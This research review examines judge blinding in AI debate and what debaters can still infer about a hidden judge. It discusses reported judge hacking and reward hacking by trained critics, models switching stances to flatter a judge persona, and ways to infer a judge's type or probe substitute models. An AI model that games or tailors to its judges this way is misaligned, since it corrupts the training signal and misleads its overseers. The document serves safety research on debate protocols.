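# Hiding the judge's identity from AI debaters, and what debaters can still infer

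## Debate, judges and what hiding the judge is meant to prevent

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the method as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

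Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument, rather than listing every argument, until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle. If both are strong players, the line they chose is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue. Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealized version of debate, where the judge is a fast algorithm, perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. A judge who checks answers directly can handle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify.

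The judge's verdict serves as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to repeat whatever earns it reward, and debaters earn reward by winning. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict their verdicts and letting it judge most debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Google DeepMind that used an AI judge from the start. One debater solved mathematics problems and the other attacked the solution, while a weaker model, which was never updated, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They compared this with training a lone solver on the same judge's votes. The lone solver's reward kept climbing while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking.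 With a critic, accuracy held up, and peak accuracy closed about 45% of the gap between the lone solver and a system trained on the true answers.

Debate depends on the premise that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, honesty is the winning strategy and debaters should learn it in training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the premise as a key requirement that is still being studied. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) offers some support. In that study, skilled human debaters argued about short stories that the judges could not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be lying.

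But that premise depends on the judge, because a refutation only counts if this particular judge accepts it. The first debate experiment shows the problem on a small scale. Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge and let two players, one honest and one lying, reveal six pixels of a handwritten digit between them. The players could consult the judge freely while they searched for their moves. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, but the lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly. Irving and colleagues suspected that the clustering came from a rule that allowed players to show only non-blank pixels, but whatever the cause, the liars had found where that judge was weak.

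### Questions without an answer key

In mathematics, researchers can withhold the true answers from the judge and use them to catch a debater that wins by fooling the judge, which is how Kenton and colleagues measured the hacking. Many questions have no such answer key. In a blog post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton list writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research as examples, and observe that convincing an AI judge is often easier than doing the task correctly. Moral and political questions also lack an answer key. If a judge favours the answer that fits their politics, the verdict looks the same as one based on the arguments, and training rewards the winning debater either way.

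This bias is well documented in people. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They asked what one debater could say if the other opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the same tendency in people who rate AI answers, who may endorse responses that match their own beliefs and worldviews. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, they warn that poor training signals on such questions risk amplifying sycophancy, an AI system's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

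A debater that knows who is judging can exploit the judge's weaknesses much more precisely than one that has to guess. Blinding is meant to prevent this, and the term covers any measure that keeps information about the judge from the debaters.

Hiding the judge's identity can also remove information that debaters need. In the holiday example, Alice's best argument was about the judge's passport. Michael and colleagues point out that when a question depends on the asker's situation and goals, debaters have to read that context from a profile, infer it or ask for it. Julian Michael went further in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He argued that debaters need to understand the values of the person they serve just to know which arguments are relevant, and that no single debater could serve everyone because people value different things. Designers can reduce the damage by separating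 facts that the right answer depends on from opinions that only the verdict depends on. A passport affects where someone should travel, while a judge's party membership has no bearing on whether a tax cut raised employment, so designers can write the passport into the question and withhold the party. This distinction is much harder to draw for questions like "is this tax fair?", where blinding seems most needed.

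### The name, the type and the weak spots

"Hiding the judge" can mean hiding which individual is judging, what type of judge it is, or what persuades that judge. A measure that hides one of these may not hide the others.

The judge's individual identity is the easiest to hide. Michael and colleagues hid it on their debating platform, where participants could not see who else was in a debate until they had filled in a feedback form afterwards. A judge type is a group of judges who respond to arguments alike, for instance because they share a political outlook. Even without a name, debaters can still infer the judge's likely type if the judge pool, the set of judges who might be assigned to the debate, consists mostly of one type. If nine in ten judges in a pool are secular graduates in their twenties, a debater can write for that group and lose very little by not knowing the judge's name.

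Even when the judge's type is hidden too, debaters can still exploit weaknesses that most people share. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one debate each about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the reader on an early claim, including logical fallacies, using heavy professional jargon or simply writing more. Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the trick, and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect did. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), though the study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick. The debaters knew nothing about the person reading. However, the team had tested each manipulated debate on six AI models beforehand and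 kept it only if at least one model moved towards the trick and none moved away. Because of this selection, the 8.6-point effect is probably larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce. Debaters could use the same method, practising on substitutes, to find out what persuades a hidden judge.

An AI judge's identity is the model together with its instructions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about each topic in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. After reading the debates, the judge was right 93% of the time with true beliefs and 8% with false ones. To a debater, these are in effect two different judges, and knowing only that Claude is judging would leave out most of what is useful to know.

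Copies of one AI judge with the same instructions also respond alike, apart from some randomness, so whatever works on one copy tends to work on the rest. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the same judge scored every debate, and the critic learned the judge's weakness from its votes alone. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. The researchers then imposed a cap of at most 150 words, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic still used bold type and capital letters and claimed that flaws were catastrophic and irrefutable. Researchers call this kind of exploitation of a judge's systematic errors "judge hacking". Removing the judge model's name from the debaters' instructions would not have prevented it, because a debater can learn what wins from experience without knowing who the judge is.

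### From a clue to a changed verdict

Blinding is meant to interrupt a sequence of four steps. A debater receives evidence about the judge, infers something from it, tailors its case (changes its stance or arguments to suit the judge), and thereby changes the verdict. The harm requires every step. A debater may draw the wrong conclusion from a clue, or guess the judge's politics correctly but write a clumsy appeal that backfires.

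How much a debater can tailor to the judge depends on the rules. When designers assign the sides, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment, a debater can only choose arguments and tone. Under the original rules of Irving and colleagues, debaters choose their own answers, so two debaters who know the judge's opinion can both open with it. This removes the usual safeguard of an opponent with a reason to object. I expect blinding to matter more under these rules than under assigned sides.

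Blinding gives debaters less evidence about the judge. Other measures make tailoring arguments to the judge less effective. An opponent can tell the judge that it is being flattered, and Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which makes targeting any one of them less useful.

Debaters can get evidence about the judge through five channels. The make-up of the judge pool lets a debater make a first guess before the judge writes anything. Metadata and the interface can reveal a name, a language setting or the time of the judge's reply. The judge's spelling, vocabulary and tone give clues about who is writing. The judge's choice of topics and questions shows what the judge cares about and already doubts. Past verdicts, which a debater may read in a record or learn from in training, show which arguments have won.

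Hiding a fact can fail if people can infer it from other information. For example, a platform may delete the field for nationality but still deliver a message that spells "colour" with a u, which suggests the writer isn't American.

### How much a clue is worth

Knowing the base rates, meaning the share of each type of judge in the pool, helps to tell a serious leak from a trivial one. Suppose 60% of the judges lean left and 40% lean right. A debater with no other evidence does best to guess "left", and is right 60% of the time.

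Now the judge's first message contains a phrase that 30% of left-leaning judges would use and 20% of right-leaning ones. The clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is from one type of judge than from the other, is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. Among 1,000 judges, 180 of the 600 on the left use the phrase, and 80 of the 400 on the right do. So 180 of the 260 judges who use it lean left, or about 69%. A quicker method is to multiply the starting odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, by the likelihood ratio, which gives 2.25 to 1, the same 69%.

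One such clue is weak, but a debater can combine several. If the clues are independent, a second of the same strength raises the probability that the guess is right to 77%, and a third to about 84%. Two words from the same regional dialect are not independent and are closer to one clue than to two. A long debate with several messages from the judge gives a patient debater many chances to find clues.

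Counting correct guesses can also miss a leak. When the phrase is absent, 420 of the remaining 740 judges lean left, about 57%, so the debater still guesses "left". Its guess is therefore the same for every judge and is right 60% of the time, as before, but it can now press a left-wing appeal when the phrase is present and hold back when it is absent. Residual leakage is what a debater can still infer after blinding, beyond the base rate.

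Information about larger pools is easier to count in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Michael and colleagues had 19 people who served as both debaters and judges, so each debater faced at most 18 possible judges. If all 18 were equally likely, identifying the judge would take a little over four bits. Learning which of two equally common types the judge belongs to takes one bit. A debater therefore needs much less information to discover the judge's type than the judge's name, and the type is usually more useful for winning.

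### What researchers have tested

Direct experiments on judge blinding in AI debate are scarce. A proper test would run the same debates with the judge disclosed and with the judge hidden, then compare the verdicts. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues with 507 participants, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The team recorded the judges' prior beliefs but withheld them from the debaters in every condition, so the results can't show what effect withholding them had. The human debates of Michael and colleagues also lack this comparison. Carro and colleagues came closest to a test in a 2025 study. They asked models to choose a side with and without a description of the judge, but held no debates in the condition without one.

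Most of the evidence therefore comes from neighbouring fields, and each fits imperfectly. Studies of anonymous peer review measure how often reviewers can name a paper's author, but a paper is long and full of citations, while a judge may write only three sentences. Work on authorship attribution identifies writers from their style, usually by comparing the text with known samples of each candidate's writing, which a debater may not have. Attribute inference, which means guessing traits such as age or political outlook from what someone writes, is closer to what a debater would want to do. Persuasion research covers the last step by testing whether messages tailored to a person change more minds than generic ones, but usually with no opponent to reply.

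## What a debater gains from knowing its judge

Researchers have tested in debates whether AI models pick the side their judge favours. They have also studied whether arguments work better when tailored to a person, but mostly in one-to-one persuasion. The two sets of results suggest very different amounts of harm that blinding could prevent.

### Choosing the side the judge prefers

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a doctor learns that a patient's insurance won't pay for a life-saving operation and must decide whether to operate anyway and cover the supplies. The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its prior stance. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model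 changed its answer. The models were very consistent on the remaining 145, so a later change of stance is unlikely to be noise.

For these scenarios, the researchers wrote judge personas by hand, each meant to clash with the model's beliefs. In one case, the model had ranked duty above retribution, so they described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and asked which of two stances it would defend. Then they asked again without describing the judge.

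When the models could see the judge's persona, they often dropped their prior stance for the one the judge would like. They rarely did so without it, and this gap appeared in all four models. Carro and colleagues checked it with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two conditions produced different outcomes and measures whether those cases fall mostly on one side. If the persona made no difference, a split as lopsided as theirs would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

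The prospect of facing an opponent did not reliably discourage switching. The team also tested the choice in consultancy, where a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy than in debate, which fits the hope that expecting a rebuttal keeps a debater honest. But the two GPT models switched more often when they were about to face an opponent.

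Withholding the description therefore removed most of the stance-switching, which is about as good a result as blinding could produce. It was also an easy case, because the persona plainly stated the judge's character in the question itself, whereas a debater in a blinded protocol would have to infer it from limited clues. Every persona also clashed with the model's own view, so the experiment shows switching at its most frequent. In an ordinary pool, many judges would already agree with the debater, and knowing this would not change its choice.

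The study can't show whether switching wins debates. The debaters addressed their arguments to a vindictive judge, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decided the debates, never received that persona, and the researchers told it to stay objective. There are also no verdicts from the condition without a persona for comparison.

In the available verdicts, all four models won more often when they argued for what they had believed beforehand. This could mean that a debater loses some persuasive force when it changes sides to please the judge, but poor arguments are an unlikely reason for the losses. When Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare single arguments, it rated the ones that went against a debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Haiku's own opinions are a more likely explanation. Across repeated debates on the same scenario, it picked the same stance about 85% of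 the time, whoever was arguing, and the researchers took this as a sign that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. If Haiku shares many moral views with the other models, the debaters that stuck to their beliefs were also agreeing with the real judge without knowing it.

Other experiments suggest that agreeing with an AI judge helps a debater a great deal. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked models to rate persuasive arguments. A bare assertion that fitted the model's trained beliefs scored higher than a well-crafted argument against them, even when the model was told to judge only rhetoric. In the 2026 experiment where Carro's team planted beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4, the side that matched the judge's belief won more than nine debates in ten. Suppose half the judges in a pool held each belief, and one debater could choose its side and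 leave the other to its opponent. At that rate, the debater would win about half its debates if it chose blindly, and more than nine in ten if it knew the judge's belief.

Human judges are less rigid, and debate corrected many of their errors in the same 2026 study. Still, the most valuable fact a debater can have about its judge is probably one that helps it choose which answer to defend. Assigning the sides removes that choice without removing any context.

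### Fitting the argument to the person

A debater that is assigned a side can still tailor its arguments to the judge, but the evidence on what it gains by doing so is disputed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each person a topic and a side at random, and an opponent that was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and took about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

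In the study's best-known result, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side when they debated GPT-4 with personal data than when they debated a human without it. This figure combines the effect of GPT-4 with the effect of the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human baseline, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be zero. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so giving GPT-4 the data was associated with about 49% higher odds.

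That 49% is the relevant figure for blinding, but the study was too small to establish it. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) traced this to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% rise in the odds, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the true effect could be nothing or more than a doubling. They now write that the comparison can't establish on its own that personalization adds anything.

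The 81.2% is relative to human debaters, which readers can easily miss. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports 81.7% from 820 participants, also relative to human debaters. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites that version among studies in which personalized messages beat generic ones, although the cited study mainly compared GPT-4 with people.

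Tailoring to a judge may be hard to detect. Salvi and colleagues compared the texts that GPT-4 wrote with and without personal data, and found almost no difference in length, tone or use of analytical language. They suspect that the data instead changed which issues GPT-4 raised. If so, an opponent or monitor looking for flattery would find none. A debater who talks about school budgets to one judge and personal freedom to another may look sincere in each transcript.

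A much larger study found that personalization hardly matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models about political issues, 707 in all, and measured their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. They tried personalization in three ways:

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
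- They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on conversations that included this information along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be, on the same personal data, and sent the participant the reply that scored highest.

Personalization increased opinion change by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and never by more than one point under any method. A typical conversation in these experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to use moral reframing (presenting a case in terms of the listener's values) was less effective than the basic instruction.

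### The cost of a wrong guess

A debater that doesn't know its judge has to guess, and a wrong guess may make its argument less persuasive. Caffier and colleagues measured this effect using donations. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants in the US, each person read six short social media appeals for cancer charities and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, some addressed the reader's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some addressed a different kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. People wrote half of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

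The two experiments found different effects of tailoring. In the first, appeals tailored to the right person raised no more money than generic ones, but appeals tailored to the wrong person raised less. In the second, appeals tailored to the right person drew an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals, while appeals tailored to the wrong person drew about as much as generic ones (11.0%).

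Readers' ratings of the appeals were more consistent. In both experiments, they rated GPT-4.5's misdirected appeals as less persuasive than its generic ones. In the second, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.55 for misdirected appeals, 4.94 for generic ones and 4.93 for well-aimed ones. Readers didn't rate the human writers' misdirected appeals lower than their generic ones, perhaps because the model relied more heavily on its targeting instructions than the writers did, though the experiments didn't test this.

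The size of this penalty determines how much blinding achieves. Suppose that a well-aimed argument gains a debater *g* over a generic one, that a misdirected argument loses *l*, and that the debater guesses the judge's type correctly with probability *p*. Tailoring then gains it, on average,

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*.

Suppose 60% of judges lean left, 40% lean right, and a debater always appeals to left-leaning judges. It gains *g* when it matches the judge's leaning, which it could do every time if it knew the judge. If a mismatch loses it *g*, its expected gain is 0.6*g* − 0.4*g*, or 0.2*g*, so hiding the judge removes four-fifths of the gain from knowing it. If a mismatch loses it nothing, its expected gain is 0.6*g*, so hiding the judge removes only two-fifths.

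The same calculation shows why small leaks can matter. When a wrong guess about the judge does a lot of harm, one clue that raises the debater's confidence from 60% to 69% nearly doubles its expected gain, from 0.2*g* to about 0.38*g*.

The donation results don't show which case is realistic. Measured by money given in the second experiment, a matched appeal gained 2.6 points and a mismatched one lost 0.1, so tailoring would be worthwhile for anyone more than about 4% sure of the target. But tailoring would never be worthwhile judging by the ratings of GPT-4.5's appeals, where a match gained nothing and a mismatch lost 0.39. The researchers also built the mismatched appeals from profiles meant to clash with the reader's, which made them unusually bad guesses. A debater that has read a judge's messages may get the age wrong but the politics right, and would probably lose less.

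### Why the studies disagree

After the correction, the results of Salvi and Hackenburg no longer contradict each other outright. The corrected interval runs from a slight decrease in the odds to more than double, so it is compatible with an effect as small as the one in the larger study. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) doesn't settle the matter either. It combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found no overall difference, but the results varied widely. Model, conversation format and subject together accounted for most of the variation. Only one of the 12 estimates came from a personalized condition, and that estimate was from Salvi's team.

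The comparison groups were also very different. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations lasted seven turns on average, and a model without a profile could still read everything the participant wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to the conversation itself. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants argued for a randomly assigned side, so their messages revealed less about what they really thought and a profile had more to add. If this explains the gap, withholding the judge's profile would do little good where the judge chats freely with the debaters, and rather more where the judge stays silent.

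The benefit of knowing the listener may also depend on how much the persuader can write. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose one or two points, and knowing the listener helps with that choice. The models in the larger study could make far more points, and one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. A persuader that can try every argument has less need to know which one will work. Debates often have tight word limits, such as the 150-word cap that Kenton's team imposed on its critic, so they are closer to Salvi's setting.

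The choice of topic doesn't clearly explain why the results differ. Personalized GPT-4 clearly outdid human opponents on propositions where people held weak or moderate opinions. On the most divisive ones its advantage was no longer statistically significant, which would fit the small effects that Hackenburg's team found on political issues. But the estimate for divisive topics was still a 64% rise in the odds, with an interval from −15% to +216%, so we can't conclude from these data that tailoring stops working there.

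The quality of the personal data doesn't explain the gap either, because the team with better data found less benefit. Salvi's team supplied six demographic facts, while Hackenburg's supplied the person's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it, which is close to what a debater would most like to know about a judge. Whether the data are correct does seem to matter, as the ratings in the donation experiments show.

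### Debaters trained to win

Except in some conditions of Hackenburg's study, these persuaders were all general-purpose models following an instruction. Salvi and colleagues only told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information", and they expect that better prompts, fine-tuning or psychological data would produce stronger effects. Carro and colleagues didn't train their debaters to debate either. A debater trained under the full protocol could learn over many games which appeals work on which judges.

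Training also reinforces advantages too small for an experiment to detect. Suppose tailoring raised a debater's win rate from 50% to 51%. Researchers would need about 20,000 debates for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, far more than any study of human judges has included. Training doesn't depend on a significance test. If tailored arguments win slightly more often, they earn slightly more reward, and over enough debates the debater comes to use them more.

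Hackenburg's study is the best evidence against this worry, because it also tested personalization with trained models, and the effect still stayed below one point. But the training was fairly mild. Fine-tuning taught models to imitate successful conversations, which didn't make them significantly more persuasive even without personal data. The reward model chose among 12 or 20 replies that another model had already written, so it couldn't select an appeal that model wouldn't write. Hackenburg and colleagues say the reward model's general effect is probably a lower bound, because it compared only replies written under the same instructions and couldn't choose between strategies. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the debater itself, which can then produce arguments that no prompt would have drawn out.

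Training could also produce debaters that tailor little. The reward model raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.32 points with no personal data, and a debater may find it easier to learn tricks that work on nearly everyone than a different approach for each judge. A debate also has an opponent who can expose a slanted case, and none of the persuasion experiments included one. Salvi's participants argued back, but they were also the people whose opinions the researchers measured. When both debaters know the judge, their tailoring may partly cancel out, although the verdict could then depend on who tailors better.

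The 2026 work discussed here leaves the question open, because the correction reanalyses old debates and the donation experiments used single messages from an untrained model. A direct test would train two sets of debaters on the same questions and the same pool of judges, but show the judge's profile to only one set. Researchers could then compare how often judges reach the right answer with each set. They could also borrow a method from the donation experiments and give the informed debaters a wrong profile after training. If the informed debaters then won less often than those who had never seen a profile, they would have learned to tailor their arguments to the profile.

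## What a debater knows before the debate: the make-up of the judge pool

Designers can hide which member of the pool is judging, but a debater may still know what kind of people the pool contains.

### Where a debater learns about the pool

Language models train on public text, some of which describes the people who rate AI answers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys what five companies had published about how they align their models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 53% of them were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. Anthropic's raters for its early assistant all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and about 80% were 45 or younger. OpenAI later gave no such details for GPT-4 or its successors, and in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude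 4, Anthropic wrote only that it works with several data work platforms.

Academic researchers usually report where they found their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks, in which people label or rate text, from 1,603 papers. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers stated where the raters were recruited, but for only 24% did they state the raters' language proficiency. The study recommends that research on subjective or social topics also publish details such as age, gender and political orientation, because these can affect people's judgments. Readers need that information to interpret the results, but it would also give a debater the base rates for the pool. Designers could reduce this problem by publishing the figures only after they stop using the pool.

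In a small pool, group statistics can nearly identify individuals. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes six annotators living in Germany, four women and two men, aged 19 to 60. Five were White and one was Asian. Four were native speakers of German, one had grown up speaking Portuguese and one Japanese. If these six were judging debates, a single clue that the judge's first language was Japanese would be enough to identify the judge.

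Designers can withhold the make-up of the judge pool, but a debater may still learn the pool's preferences through training. The safest assumption is that debaters know the make-up. They may be unable to use it, because a demographic fact helps only if it predicts verdicts. For example, knowing that most judges are under 35 doesn't help on a question where younger and older judges respond to the same arguments.

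### What the judge's type is worth

Suppose a debater can choose among several arguments and knows how often each one wins with each type of judge. If it also knows the judge's type, it can pick the best argument for that type every time. If it knows only the pool, it has to pick one argument for everyone. The value of knowing the type, V, is the difference between the average win rates of these two strategies:

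V = Σₜ πₜ × maxₐ w(a, t) − maxₐ Σₜ πₜ × w(a, t)

Here πₜ is the share of type t in the pool, and w(a, t) is how often argument a wins with judges of that type. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information.

In the following invented example, argument X suits type A, argument Y suits type B, and argument Z is neutral.

| Argument | Type A | Type B | Pool of 50% A, 50% B | Pool of 80% A, 20% B |
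|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 40% | 55% | 64% |
| Y | 45% | 65% | 55% | 49% |
| Z | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Best argument for each type | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 69% |

In the evenly split pool, a blinded debater does best with Z and wins 57% of its debates. A debater that knows each judge's type uses X with type A and Y with type B, and wins 67.5%, so V is 10.5 points. When 80% of the judges are type A, the blinded debater switches to X and wins 64%. Knowing the type would raise this to 69%, so V falls to 5 points. Blinding therefore protects a more uniform pool less, and even a blinded debater can exploit such a pool more, winning seven points more often than in the even pool.

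The debater's best argument depends on p, the probability that the judge is type A. X wins 70p + 40(1 − p) per cent of the time, or 40 + 30p, which exceeds Z's 57% win rate only when p is above 17/30, or about 57%. Y wins 45p + 65(1 − p) per cent of the time, or 65 − 20p, which exceeds Z's win rate only when p is below 40%. The debater should therefore use X when p is above about 57%, Y when it is below 40%, and Z in between.

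These thresholds also determine which clues help the debater. Suppose 30% of type A judges and 20% of type B judges use a certain phrase, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In the even pool, seeing the phrase raises the probability of type A from 50% to 60%, just enough to make X the better choice. X then wins 58% of the time, one percentage point more than Z. Because the phrase appears in a quarter of debates, it raises the debater's average win rate by a quarter of a point. In the 80/20 pool the phrase doesn't help, because X is the best argument with or without it. The debater would abandon X there only after seeing evidence that type B judges are more than three times as likely to produce as type A judges.

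V can be zero even when types respond very differently. If argument X won 90% of the time with type A and 50% with type B, and no other argument did better with either, the debater would use X with every judge, and knowing the judge's type wouldn't help.

Studies of political persuasion have measured something close to V by comparing targeted messages with the best single message for everyone, but they disagree about its size. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, concludes that targeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive one. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 wrote using correct political and demographic facts about the reader showed no advantage over its best untargeted message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stress that this experiment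 tested one model with one way of prompting it, and that stronger models may gain more from targeting. By contrast, *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) reports that targeted messages from Tappin and colleagues did up to 70% better than the best general one.

All of these researchers compared ways of arguing for a given position. V can be far larger when the debater also chooses which position to defend. It would be over 40 points in a pool split evenly between the opposite beliefs that Carro and colleagues gave an AI judge.

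### Weaknesses that every type shares

Judges can be easy to manipulate even when V is small. A trick that adds ten points with every type of judge raises both terms of the formula equally and leaves V unchanged, so blinding does nothing to stop it.

The rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested come close to this, since their 8.6-point effect required no knowledge of the reader. The study used 68 debates, with one plain and 16 manipulated versions for each of four detective stories. The uncertain estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for logical fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and the study found no evidence that the four devices differed. The 8.6 points are an average over all participants, so some types of reader may be more susceptible than others. But a debater could use these devices on everyone and still gain on average.

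The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. The gap may partly reflect what kind of people notice manipulation, but it suggests that training judges to spot rhetorical tricks could help where blinding can't.

Speaking order may matter even more. Judges named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap. If the effect is real, designers can remove the advantage by randomizing the order.

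A pool can also be less divided than its members' labels suggest. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In each session, the judge heard either two copies of GPT-4o debating a claim or one copy arguing for an assigned answer. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after debates than after single-adviser sessions. The gain among sceptics was only 4.7 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

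Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, although the figures above make it look much better suited to mainstream judges. Mainstream judges went from 64.2% before a debate to 71.1% after it, and sceptics went from 62.0% to 69.0%. The groups diverged only with a single adviser, where mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 56% and sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of sessions and sceptics in 60.9%.

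A dishonest adviser would therefore have had good reason to want a mainstream judge, while a dishonest debater facing an opponent would have gained little from knowing the judge's beliefs. The evidence for this contrast is only suggestive, because a direct test of whether the judge's beliefs mattered more with one adviser than with two debaters was not significant (p = 0.13). The two groups of judges were also about equally accurate at the start, so their general beliefs about COVID-19 were a poor guide to how often they would be right on these particular claims.

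Rahman and colleagues also compared disclosing the judge's identity to debaters with hiding it, though only with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the human participants' demographics and beliefs. Hiding the persona from the debaters made almost no difference to the judges' accuracy, which was 78.5% with the persona visible and 77.3% with it hidden. But either both debaters saw the persona or neither did, so any tailoring may have cancelled out, and no one had trained these debaters to win.

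### When the judge is an AI model

If one AI model judges every debate, the pool contains only one type of judge, so V is zero. How well the debater can tailor its arguments to the judge then depends on how well it can predict that model. If the judge's weights are public, the debater's developers can run a copy, and so can a debater with access to enough computing power. Such a debater can test arguments on the copy before using one in the debate.

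A debater without a copy of the judge could practise on another model, and this would often work. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges each chose the better of two answers for about 50,000 pairs. Two judges agreed on 74.0% of the pairs on average, so a debater that used one model to predict another's choice would be right about three times in four. But agreement fell to 49.8%, no better than chance, on pairs where at least a third of the judges favoured the less popular answer. A low figure was inevitable because Cao and colleagues selected these pairs for disagreement, but they are also the cases where knowing the particular judge would help most.

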